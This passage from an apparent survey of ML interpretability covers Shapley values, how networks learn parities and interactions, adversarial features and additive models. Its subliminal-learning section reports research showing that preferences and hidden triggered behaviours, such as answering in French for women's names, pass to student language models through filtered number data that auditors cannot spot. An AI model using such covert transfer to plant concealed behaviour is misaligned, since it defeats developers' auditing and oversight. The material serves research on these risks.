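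*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes an "indirect influence debate" over whether a feature that the model doesn't use should get any credit. A bank that drops sex from its model but keeps features that reveal it may still discriminate, which is a reason to give sex some credit. But crediting a feature that the model ignores doesn't help an applicant who wants to know which entry on her form to correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) matches the marginal version to the question of how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to a baseline value, and the conditional version to the question of how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the feature's value. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes separating the model's contribution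 to a feature's credit from the contribution of correlation between features. In the income example, all of the 0.4 for savings comes from the correlation.

### Estimating conditional Shapley values

Calculating conditional values requires the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, for every possible set of known features. Eight features give 254 such sets, excluding the empty and full sets. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) compared ways of estimating these values in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, using simulated data with eight normally distributed features and correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 between neighbouring features. They used 1,000 records for training and explained 250 predictions, for which they could calculate the true conditional values very precisely.

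The functions ranged from a plain linear one to curved ones with up to four pairwise interactions. When the features were correlated and the function contained interactions, the most accurate methods assumed that the features followed a normal distribution or a close relative of it. This assumption was true in the simulations, so the result shows how well these methods work when the analyst already knows the shape of the distribution. For the linear function, the most accurate method was to fit a separate linear regression to the model's outputs for each set of features. This method did poorly when there were interactions because it could not represent them. Treating correlated features as independent, which gives the marginal values, was among the least accurate methods for the linear function. It did relatively better with only 100 training records, because there was little data for estimating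 the dependence.

The methods varied widely in computing time. For a curved function with two interactions, the method that assumed a normal distribution needed nearly 16 million model outputs and 37 minutes of processor time to explain 250 predictions. The best regression method took under two minutes, almost all of it spent on training, and one neural network took almost 14 hours.

When the distribution is unknown, Olsen and colleagues recommend either a generative method, which learns the distribution from the data, or regressions similar in form to the model. The generative method can only be as accurate as the available records allow, and the regressions require some idea of the form of the model's function. An analyst therefore has to reduce one source of opacity before using these methods to reduce the other.

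### Explanations as estimates

Freiesleben and colleagues attribute much of the controversy to confusing two goals. An auditor wants to learn about the model and may care how it behaves on unrealistic inputs. A scientist wants to use the model to learn about the world, so she cares only about properties of the model that correspond to something in the world. For the scientist, they propose starting with a question about the joint distribution and designing the explanation method to estimate the answer.

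In the example of the pupils' grades, the researcher first writes her question as a formula, E[Y | language grade], where Y is the mathematics grade. She then checks that an ideal model could answer it if she knew how the other attributes vary among pupils with each language grade. The rule for turning a model into an answer must also be continuous, so that a nearly ideal model gives a nearly correct answer. Since she has only a sample of pupils, she estimates the necessary averages from it, then calculates how far off the result may be.

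Here the right curve is the average score among people who actually have each value. In the income example, this kind of average gave savings a slope of 0.8. That slope is misleading about how f works, but it correctly describes how the expected score varies with savings.

The uncertainty consists of estimation error, from averaging over a limited number of pupils, and model error, from using a trained network instead of the ideal one. The curve suggests that mathematics grades depend strongly on language grades only between about 8 and 17 on a scale from 0 to 20. The 95 percent confidence band is narrow in this range but wide outside it, where there are few pupils. Without the band, the flat ends of the curve would look like a finding. Most of the uncertainty is model error.

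The band assumes that training would produce the ideal model on average over many datasets, and nobody can test this assumption. To have enough pupils at each grade, the researcher also adds copies of the records with the language grade raised or lowered by up to three points, on the grounds that grading is inconsistent. The result therefore depends partly on her own belief about the distribution. An auditor can ignore model error because she is studying the trained model itself.

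### What known functions leave untested

Experimenters who test explanation methods on synthetic data have to choose which answer counts as correct. Janzing and colleagues chose the effect of each input on a linear formula, and found that marginal values were better. Frye and colleagues chose the features that break the usual correlations, and found that conditional values were better. More simulations of either kind wouldn't settle the dispute, because it is about which answer an explanation should give.

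The tests also cover only simple cases. Olsen and colleagues' functions had no interactions among more than two features, and Chen and colleagues' simulated drug response was a plain sum. Real features can depend on one another in less regular ways than normal distributions allow, as pregnancy and sex do. A failure in a simple simulation proves that a method can go wrong even there, but a success is weaker evidence because it may depend on the experimenters' choice of distribution or function.

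With real data, usually nobody knows the correct answer. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by permutation importance but low when they shuffled its values and retrained the forest. The simulations give reason to suspect that extrapolation contributes to this difference, but the rental data alone can't show how much.

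## Training experiments on which dependencies networks learn

Researchers who construct their own data know which dependencies it contains, so they can train a network on it and check which ones the network learns, and when. Such experiments can show that a network is able to learn a given kind of dependency, but not how common that kind is in models trained on ordinary data.

### Parities

In theory, parities of fair bits are hard for gradient descent to learn because it relies on averages. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested how hard they are in practice by training networks on strings of n random bits, each labeled with the parity of k of its bits. The networks had to find the k bits from the examples alone.

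The main experiments covered 15 designs, from single units to wide two-layer networks, with n = 10, 20 or 30 and k = 2, 3 or 4. For every combination of design, n and k, at least one of four learning rates (the size of the training steps) reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts. With n = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible sets of bits. In almost all designs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose quickly.

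Training does not seem to find the right bits by luck, although it can look that way. Random guessing would sometimes succeed almost at once, but Barak and colleagues saw no success near the start in a million runs. The time to success depended mainly on the network's initial weights, and much less on which examples it received.

In a small example, the input is five bits written as +1 or −1, and the label y is the product of the first two. A single unit outputs max(0, w₁x₁ + … + w₅x₅), all its weights start at 1, and the loss is −y times the output. Averaged over all 32 inputs, the first training step raises the two relevant weights by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other three by 1/16. This unit can't compute the parity, but its weights are already larger on the two relevant bits than on the others. For a parity of k bits out of n, the difference shrinks as n grows, roughly as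 n^(−(k−1)/2), so training has to accumulate it over many examples.

During the plateau, Barak and colleagues could see the network's progress in its weights, which moved further and further from their starting values while accuracy stayed flat. Someone who tested only the network's outputs would conclude that it was learning nothing.

These results are consistent with the theorems on parities. The number of training steps grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of k, and the growth gets worse for larger n, so learning long parities remains infeasible. Barak and colleagues' proof for standard two-layer networks covers less than the experiments do, because it assumes special starting weights and about nᵏ examples per step. In the experiments, training often succeeded with one example per step.

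### Staircases and leaps

A network can learn a high-order interaction much more easily if lower-order ones lead up to it. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four bits with values +1 and −1, hidden among d independent bits:

h₁ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

h₂ = z₁z₂z₃z₄

h₁ and h₂ both contain the same four-way interaction. In h₁, called a staircase, z₁ has a main effect that the network learns quickly. Once the network's output depends on z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes the dependence on z₂ easy to learn, and so on up to z₄. For h₂, the network has to learn the dependence on all four bits at once.

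The leap of a function, L, measures this difficulty. When the function's terms are ordered to introduce new features as gradually as possible, L is the largest number of new features any one term introduces. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of training steps needed, with a fresh example at each step, grows like d^(L−1), or like d if L is 1.

| Function | Highest order | Leap | Growth in steps | For d = 100 |
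|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 1 | d | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 2 | d | 100 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 |

The last column leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so it is useful only for comparing the rows.

In one experiment with d = 100 bits, the target was the sum of the first bit, z₁, and the products of the first 5, the first 9 and the first 14 bits. A network with 300 hidden units learned the terms one after another, with a long plateau before each drop in error. It learned the 14-way interaction in about d⁴, or 10⁸, steps. By the conjecture, learning that interaction alone would take on the order of 10²⁶ steps.

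The highest order of interaction in a function is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can learn it. Rule A from the bank example includes a three-way interaction, but its leap is only 1 when the features are independent and fair, because its main effects introduce all three facts first. An auditor can't rule out a 14-way interaction in a model just because that interaction would be almost impossible to learn on its own.

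Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture only for two-layer networks trained with a modified procedure on certain functions of normally distributed features. The conjecture assumes independent features and a function that depends on only a few of them. It allows rare exceptions because some leap-1 functions with special coefficients are harder to learn than their leap suggests.

### Means and covariances before higher-order statistics

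Input distributions have low-order and high-order structure too. For images, the first-order statistics are the average brightness of each pixel, the second-order statistics (covariances) describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher-order statistics describe how three or more pixels do.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, isolated these orders by making imitations of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and ships. They trained the same network from the same initial weights on the real images and on each imitation, then tested each trained network on real images.

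| Training images | What they share with the real images of each class | Steps with the same test accuracy as real training |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from a normal distribution | means and covariances only | about 50 |
| Output of an older image generator | also some higher-order structure | about 1,000 |
| Output of a more accurate generator | more higher-order structure | about 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, training on real photographs gave no better accuracy than training on coloured noise with matching means and covariances. Those steps used 6,400 images, a small part of a run that passed through the whole training set 200 times. A network pretrained on another large image collection went through the same sequence.

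A network can come to use the statistics of its data in this order without its function becoming more complex. Refinetti and colleagues showed this with a single unit whose boundary between two classes remained a straight line throughout training. Its weights first pointed along the difference between the class means, then reflected the covariances, and finally fourth-order statistics.

Equal accuracy is indirect evidence, because two networks can be right equally often about different images. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design. They trained networks only on real images and tested them on altered ones in two ways:

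- To graft statistics, they changed the images of one class as little as possible while giving them the means and covariances of another class. After 1,024 steps, one type of network assigned over 40 percent of these images to the other class, where guessing would give 10 percent.
- To delete higher-order statistics, they generated images that were as random as possible apart from a class's means, or its means and covariances. Accuracy on images with only the right means peaked earlier, and at a lower level, than accuracy on images with the right covariances too.

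The images generated for CIFAR-10 look nothing like their classes to a person. Yet early in training, a few networks on some datasets classified images whose pixels were drawn independently at random more accurately than real images. By the end of training, accuracy on the generated images had often fallen below chance.

For text, the equivalent statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs of tokens and longer runs. Belrose and colleagues generated two kinds of nonsense text. In one, they drew each token independently, according to its frequency in the training text. In the other, they drew each token according to how often it follows the one before. They then measured how well the Pythia language models predicted both kinds. These models have 14 million to 12 billion weights, and their developers published snapshots from throughout training.

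Predictions of both kinds of text improved until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, peaking earlier for single-token text than for word-pair text. They then got worse until about step 1,024. After that they improved again, at least in the larger models. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second improvement to in-context learning, meaning that a model adjusts its predictions to the text it has processed so far. In the largest model, predictions late in training did get better towards the end of each nonsense text. Good predictions of word-pair text therefore don't show that a finished model relies on word pairs.

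These tests used existing models and left the training text unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers rarely manipulate training data at a realistic scale because of the cost. However, other evidence also suggests a bias towards simple statistics. *Position* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chang and Bergen that found a part of language models that learns word pairs early. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models, from easy to hard* (2026) reports the same bias in models that generate images.

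*Position* also raises the possibility that networks favour whatever patterns are most common, and that common patterns in nature merely tend to be low-order. Frequency can't explain the parity results, because every combination of random bits is equally common. In photographs and text, frequency and order are much harder to separate.

A network that starts with simple patterns may later learn more complex ones. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 patterns from one image network and rated as complex those that became readable only in its later layers. Simple patterns, such as the colour of grass or sky, dominated early in training, while complex ones, such as ears, emerged gradually and tended to matter less to the network's decisions. The rating is relative to a single network, and it can overstate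 the complexity of patterns that earlier layers encode in a form the method can't read.

### Labels that look wrong

People can at least recognise grass and ears, but some of the patterns that networks use are invisible to them. An adversarial example is an input with changes too small for a person to notice that make a model give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such changes often alter real patterns in the data. By a pattern (their word is "feature") they mean any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks. With labels y of +1 and −1, a pattern is useful if

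E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful pattern can fail this second test. Suppose an image has 3,000 pixels, and each one equals 0.05y plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, where the label y is either 1 or −1. The sign of a single pixel predicts the label with 52 percent accuracy, and the sign of the pixels' average predicts it with 99.7 percent accuracy. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 away from the label's sign, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, makes the sign of the average wrong 99.7 percent of the time. The average involves no interactions between pixels, but a person can't see the pattern because it is spread thinly over all of them.

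To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in three steps:

1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and chose a new class for it.
2. They changed its pixels very slightly until an ordinary trained network assigned it to the new class.
3. They labelled the changed photograph with the new class.

The result looks to a person like a collection of normal photographs with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on this collection, and the network achieved good accuracy on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

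They chose the new classes in two ways. In one version they chose at random, so what a person could see in a photograph was almost useless for predicting its label. In the other, each class always received the same wrong label. If every dog is labelled "frog", a network that relies on visible content will classify normal photographs of dogs as frogs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and again found that the new networks could classify normal photographs. The networks must have used patterns that people don't see, even in the second version, where relying on visible content would have led to wrong answers.

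Ilyas and colleagues checked whether the new network had only copied quirks of the old one through the altered pixels. They trained networks of other designs on a related training set, which they built by matching a network's internal signals, and got the same results. The useful patterns therefore seem to belong to the photographs and not to one network's weights.

Researchers disagree more about how much of adversarial vulnerability these non-robust patterns explain. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use them, and a network trained on those examples learns nothing that helps with normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that non-robust patterns are one cause.

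Crawford and colleagues separate the two causes by showing each adversarial example to four more copies of the network, trained from different random starts. If the copies' outputs also change, the example probably uses a pattern in the data; otherwise it exploits a blind spot of the original network. After random crops, small rotations and colour changes, 86 percent of the blind-spot examples went back to their original class, compared with under 5 percent of ordinary adversarial examples. Blind spots accounted for a sizeable share of successful attacks when the allowed changes were very small, but most attacks used patterns in the data when the changes were larger.

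Ilyas and colleagues also tried to build a training set without non-robust patterns, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. Crawford and colleagues used a stronger attack to test a network trained on such a set. It classified only 2.0 percent of the attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6 percent for a network trained directly on adversarial examples. They conclude that the images in the training set still contain non-robust patterns.

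### Traits passed on through numbers

Some training data carries a signal that mostly affects models with a particular starting point, unlike the patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' photographs, which any suitable network can learn. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers and trained a second copy of the same original model, the student, on the rest. The student began to name the owl as its favourite animal, though it never received the instruction about owls. The preference did not pass between different original models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

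Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal signals in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. In their account, the easiest way for the student to reproduce those numbers is to learn the same shift, which also affects its answers about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it generated numbers, the trait barely transferred. A different model represents owls by a different direction, so training it on the same numbers doesn't make it favour owls.

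The signal consists of small changes in probability at a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares each token's probability under an owl instruction with its probability under a neutral one. On average, five tokens in a sequence account for about 67 percent of the total difference. A reader can't pick them out because any one of those numbers would be an ordinary choice. They stand out only when compared with the same model's probabilities without the owl instruction, which the reader doesn't have.

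Critics have asked whether the effect depends on special training settings. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 10,000 number sequences each. LoRA saves computing resources by restricting the change in each weight matrix to a few directions, whose number is called the rank. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights freely.

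Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reply that Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank. With the best learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained with rank-1 LoRA named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights were trained freely, without LoRA. With 500,000 sequences, however, the preference also transferred strongly without LoRA.

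Nief and colleagues also showed that the trait can depend on the model's standard opening instruction. A student trained with that instruction named the wolf 50 percent of the time when the test included it and 13 percent when it didn't, close to the original model's 9 percent. A tester who changed the instruction could therefore easily miss the trait. Feng and colleagues kept the instruction in both training and testing, so their results don't address this criticism.

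The need for a shared starting point also has exceptions, as Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models. Transfer between models is stronger when the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of listing numbers, but follow-up work found that people can often spot faint traces of the preference in those answers.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student could acquire something more complex than a favourite animal, namely an arbitrary function with interactions between its inputs. They created a small neural network with random weights, four inputs and four outputs, and trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of its inputs and outputs until the teacher predicted 92 percent of the variance in the outputs. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general questions, and a filter removed all digits and words related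 to the task. A student trained on the remaining text predicted 38 percent of the variance. The best linear formula, fitted directly to examples of the task, predicts 27 percent, so the student had apparently learned some of the interactions.

This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens. A student trained on the text alone predicted none of the variance, although it learned to answer with four numbers. Training on text alone did transfer another skill, letter counting. A student's accuracy at it rose from 27 to 60 percent after training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

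Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences, again using its probabilities, answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. The student's training data contained no names and no French. Someone could read all the data without learning about the rule, and could query the student many times without finding it if no prompt contained a woman's name.

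Training data alone does not determine what a student model learns. Feng and colleagues point out that the same data can transfer a trait strongly under one training setup and hardly at all under another, so they recommend that auditors of model-generated data consider how developers will use the data.

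## Measurements of interaction in trained models

Networks can learn a 14-way interaction when experimenters build one into the training data. To find out how much models trained on ordinary data depend on interactions, researchers either prevent a model from using interactions and measure how much accuracy it loses, or calculate how much of a trained model's output can be reproduced using only main effects and pairwise interactions. Each result holds only for the model, dataset and input distribution that produced it.

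### Additive models

A generalised additive model, or GAM, has the form

g(E[Y | x]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

Each f is a curve, called a shape function, that training fits to the data. The function g sets the scale on which the effects add up. For amounts such as prices, g usually leaves the value unchanged, and for yes/no outcomes it converts the probability to log-odds. A linear model is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that a GAM becomes a linear model when all features are yes/no facts, as at the bank. A common extension adds a function fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for some or all pairs of features.

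Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), in *GAM(e) Changer or Not?*, trained several such models on about 30,000 records from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A reader sees one panel per feature. With smooth curves (splines), the panel for age looks like this:

| Age | Curve | Effect on the predicted chance of a high income |
|---|---|---|
| under 30 | below zero | lowers it |
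| 30 to 50 | above zero and rising | raises it, more with each year |
| 50 to 70 | above zero, falling slightly | raises it, a little less with each year |
| 70 to 80 | rising again | raises it more |

Yes/no features such as sex appear as bars. A pair of features, such as weekly working hours and being married, appears as a heatmap whose colour shows the effect of each combination. The reader works out a prediction by taking one value from each panel, adding them to the constant and converting the total into a probability. If age is not in any pair, being 45 adds the same amount to every 45-year-old's total.

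### How much accuracy interactions add

Zschech and colleagues compared five models of this family with six standard ones on twelve datasets of 205 to 103,904 records. The table below shows six of the datasets and three of the models. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves and ten pairs from small decision trees. XGBoost also adds up decision trees, but its trees can combine many features. Lower errors and higher F1 scores are better. The F1 score measures how well a model classifies, on a scale from 0 to 1.

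| Prediction | Measure | Splines, no pairs | EBM, ten pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikes rented per hour | error | 0.182 | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| House values in California | error | 0.242 | 0.181 | 0.163 |
| Number of violent crimes | error | 0.503 | 0.311 | 0.343 |
| Airline passengers' satisfaction | F1 | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.963 |
| Income above $50,000 | F1 | 0.854 | 0.866 | 0.868 |
| Repayment of credit | F1 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.710 |

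Across all twelve datasets, the best black-box model never beat the best interpretable one by more than 0.019 in error or 0.012 in F1. Zschech and colleagues call these differences marginal, but on bike rentals, where the gap in error was largest, the EBM's error was 46 percent higher than XGBoost's. The airline result also needs a correction, because the closest interpretable model there mixes all the features before fitting its curves, so it isn't additive. The best model that fits features only separately or in pairs trails the best black-box model by 0.018.

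Bike rentals depend on at least one strong interaction. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) splits a model of bike rentals into main effects and interactions, and finds that whether a day is a working day has no main effect and affects the predictions only through pairwise interactions with other features. A likely reason is that commuters shift demand to the rush hours without changing the daily total much, which a model without pairwise interactions can't represent.

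The difference between the first two models isn't always due to pairs. On the crime data, plain linear regression, which has no pairs, has an error of 0.312, almost the same as the EBM's, so the splines did badly there for some other reason. Zschech and colleagues also left most models at their default settings, which made one additive neural network overfit badly. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tuned the settings of seven additive and seven other models on twenty datasets, in 68,500 runs, and again found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

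The largest comparison, *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), uses 300 datasets. It tests an additive model built from splines that includes every pair of features. The model ranked 11th of 29 on the regression datasets and 7th of 32 on the classification datasets. A version without pairs did worse on the datasets where it was tried. Adding three-way interactions brought no clear gain in early tests. This is the most direct evidence here on how much interaction remains beyond pairs, but it is weak because three-way terms are hard to fit. Thirty features have 435 pairs but 4,060 triples, and Dimitriadis and colleagues found models with triples too computationally demanding to pursue.

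Other surveys also find that leaving out higher-order interactions usually reduces accuracy only slightly on tabular data. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed published comparisons and found a modest trade-off in many applications, with additive models most competitive on smaller datasets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models lose accuracy where high-order interactions dominate. Those datasets are hard to identify in advance. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They could predict which method would do best from a dataset's characteristics for regression, but not for classification.

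Interactions can also account for a larger share of the variance in a model's output than a small gap in accuracy suggests. Suppose the features can explain at most 20 percent of the variance in an outcome, and main effects alone explain 18 percent. The gap is two percentage points, but interactions account for a tenth of the variance of the ideal model's output. On some datasets, comparing models' scores reveals nothing about interactions. On Zschech and colleagues' stroke data, ten of the eleven models had F1 scores between 0.927 and 0.930, including logistic regression, which has no interactions in the log-odds.

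### Breiman, Rudin and two different claims

These comparisons bear on an old dispute. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that simple, readable functions usually predict less accurately than complex ones. *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (Rudin, 2019) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Zschech and colleagues cite Rudin's demand that anyone who wants to use a black box in a critical application first prove that no interpretable model can match it.

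Rudin's case rests partly on Rashomon sets, which are sets of models with nearly the same accuracy. If the data allow many different functions in such a set, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Breiman had pointed out in the same 2001 paper that many different models can be about equally accurate.

On tabular data, the benchmarks mostly support Rudin. Those for bike rentals and airline satisfaction are exceptions, whose importance depends on how useful the extra accuracy is. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones. The same finding could support Breiman where the remaining predictive power is needed, as it might be in a hospital.

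Even where Rudin is right, the benchmarks show only that a simple accurate model exists, and the complex model in use may still compute a complicated function. The bank's rules A and B are equally accurate on its records, but the three-way interaction can account for a much larger share of the variance in A than in B. More generally, two models that are each wrong on 5 percent of cases can disagree on as many as 10 percent.

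When many functions fit the data equally well (a large Rashomon set), a simple one probably exists among them, which helps a bank that is willing to replace its model. This doesn't help a regulator who has to judge the model the bank already uses, because the larger the set, the less the simple function reveals about the others.

The differences between equally accurate models matter most where data are missing. Dimitriadis and colleagues cut connected regions out of datasets, trained models on the rest and tested them inside the missing regions. Their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, which adds up decision trees, on 18 of 22 datasets. The median advantage was about 0.12 in R², the share of variance that a model predicts. The average was 0.25, but two datasets account for more than half of that. Smooth curves seem to be a better guess than trees about regions without data,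 but they are still a guess, and some of the fitted curves and heatmaps rise and fall steeply where there are no records.

### When an additive model is hard to interpret

An additive model's panels describe its function exactly. People usually want to conclude more from them, for instance that age raises income, and such conclusions depend on the input distribution.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give an example with seven features, where the outcome is

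Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise.

X₅ is almost exactly the square of X₃, so a curve for X₃ can replace the curve for X₅. Additive neural networks trained on X₁, X₅ and X₆ had an average error of 0.528, and those trained on X₁, X₃ and X₆ had an average error of 0.539. The noise alone would give an error of 0.5, so both models are nearly as accurate as possible, but they would lead readers to different conclusions about whether X₃ or X₅ matters. Statisticians call this problem concurvity, meaning that a curve of one feature can stand in for curves of others.

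Adding pairs creates another difficulty. Zhang and colleagues use the function

f = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂,

where both features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. Someone who looks only at the single-feature terms sees two lines that slope down. But raising x₁ also raises the minimum whenever x₁ is the smaller of the two, which is half the time, so the average slope is +0.4. One remedy is a training penalty on correlations between the curves. In their experiment, it made the curves less correlated, but they still depended on each other in nonlinear ways, so the separate contribution of each feature remained unclear.

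*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) also finds that different algorithms for fitting additive models lead to different insights about the same data. In the census example, Zschech and colleagues' models give different curves for capital gains. The EBM rates several features as almost equally important, while an additive neural network relies mostly on one. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several good models instead of one, and leaving the choice of features to people who know the subject.

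### Splitting up a finished model

To learn whether a complex model already in use computes a simple function, one has to measure that model. *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) proposes three measures that work for any model: the number of features it uses, how complicated its main effects are, and its interaction strength. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) defines interaction strength as the fraction of variance that main effects cannot explain.

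Molnar and colleagues also used these measures to choose models. They searched several model types, including random forests and boosted trees, for models that did well on prediction error and on all three measures. A developer can then see how much accuracy they would lose with each reduction in interaction.

Interaction strength doesn't show whether the remainder consists of pairs or of something more complicated. The software package *midr* (2025) helps by finding the sum of terms, up to a chosen order, that best approximates a trained model. If an approximation with main effects and pairs reproduces 97 percent of the model's variance, 3 percent is left for interactions of order three and above. Schmid and colleagues applied their decomposition to a model of the biological condition of streams in the Chesapeake Bay watershed and describe the results as plausible. This is a weak test, because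 a plausible description can still be wrong about what the model computes.

Feature attributions cannot replace a functional decomposition. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* reports that x₁ and x₃ are equally important by average SHAP value in the function x₁ + x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₂x₃x₄. The decomposition shows that x₁ contributes only on its own, x₃ contributes both on its own and through interactions, and x₂ and x₄ contribute only through interactions.

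Many analysts look only at partial dependence plots. Szepannek (2019), in *How Much Can We See?*, measures how much of a model such a plot captures:

Υ = 1 − E[(f(X) − PD(X))²] / E[(f(X) − average output)²].

Υ is 1 when the plot reproduces every prediction and 0 when it does no better than the average output. He trained a random forest on 15 features to predict house prices in Boston, then added features to the plot one at a time, always choosing the one that raised Υ the most.

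| Features plotted jointly | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Υ | 0.512 | 0.759 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.931 | 0.993 |

The best single plot, for the share of lower-status residents, captures about half of the forest's variation. Adding the number of rooms brings this to about three quarters, and a joint plot of more than two features cannot be drawn. A joint plot of six features would also include their six main effects, so an additive function could produce the same table, and the table is therefore not evidence that the forest depends on six-way interactions. Υ is closer to what Caflisch and colleagues call effective dimension in the truncation sense (how many features matter), while interaction strength concerns the superposition sense (how many matter jointly).

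One cannot simply add up the single plots. Their fifteen values of Υ sum to 1.25, which can happen when features are correlated. Szepannek knew of no research on how well people can combine more than two such plots in their heads.

### Searching for interactions among hundreds of words

A 300-word film review has 44,850 pairs of words and about 4.5 million triples, so listing every possible interaction quickly becomes impractical. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the important interactions without listing them all, in inputs of up to about 1,000 parts.

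These measurements start with a single input and treat each of its n parts (words, sentences or image patches) as a switch. Switching a word off replaces it with a mask, a marker that stands for missing text. The function to explain gives the model's output for each of the 2ⁿ patterns of masks. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, masking "never" changes the model's sentiment classification from positive to negative. The following scores are invented to show the calculation.

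| "never" | "fails" | Score | Main effect of "never" | Main effect of "fails" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | +2 | +0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| masked | present | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| present | masked | −1 | +0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| masked | masked | +1 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |

The interaction accounts for 90 percent of the variance. This figure comes from the functional ANOVA decomposition, with the masks treated as independent fair bits. Each term is a coefficient times the parity function of a set of masks.

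SPEX relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the 2ⁿ coefficients are large. It finds them in four steps:

1. Query the model on 256 carefully chosen mask patterns. The results sort all the coefficients into 256 groups and give the sum of each group. Because large coefficients are rare, many groups contain just one.
2. Repeat the queries with an extra set of masks switched. This reverses the sign of a coefficient exactly when the extra set contains an odd number of its words.
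3. Work out from the sequence of reversals which words belong to the coefficient. The extra sets follow an error-correcting code, like those that protect digital messages, so some noise in the outputs does no harm.
4. Subtract the coefficients found so far, which may leave only one large coefficient in other groups, and continue.

Kang and colleagues do this with three groupings. With their settings, 1,000 words require about 38,000 queries, whereas even 100 words form about 79 million sets of up to five words.

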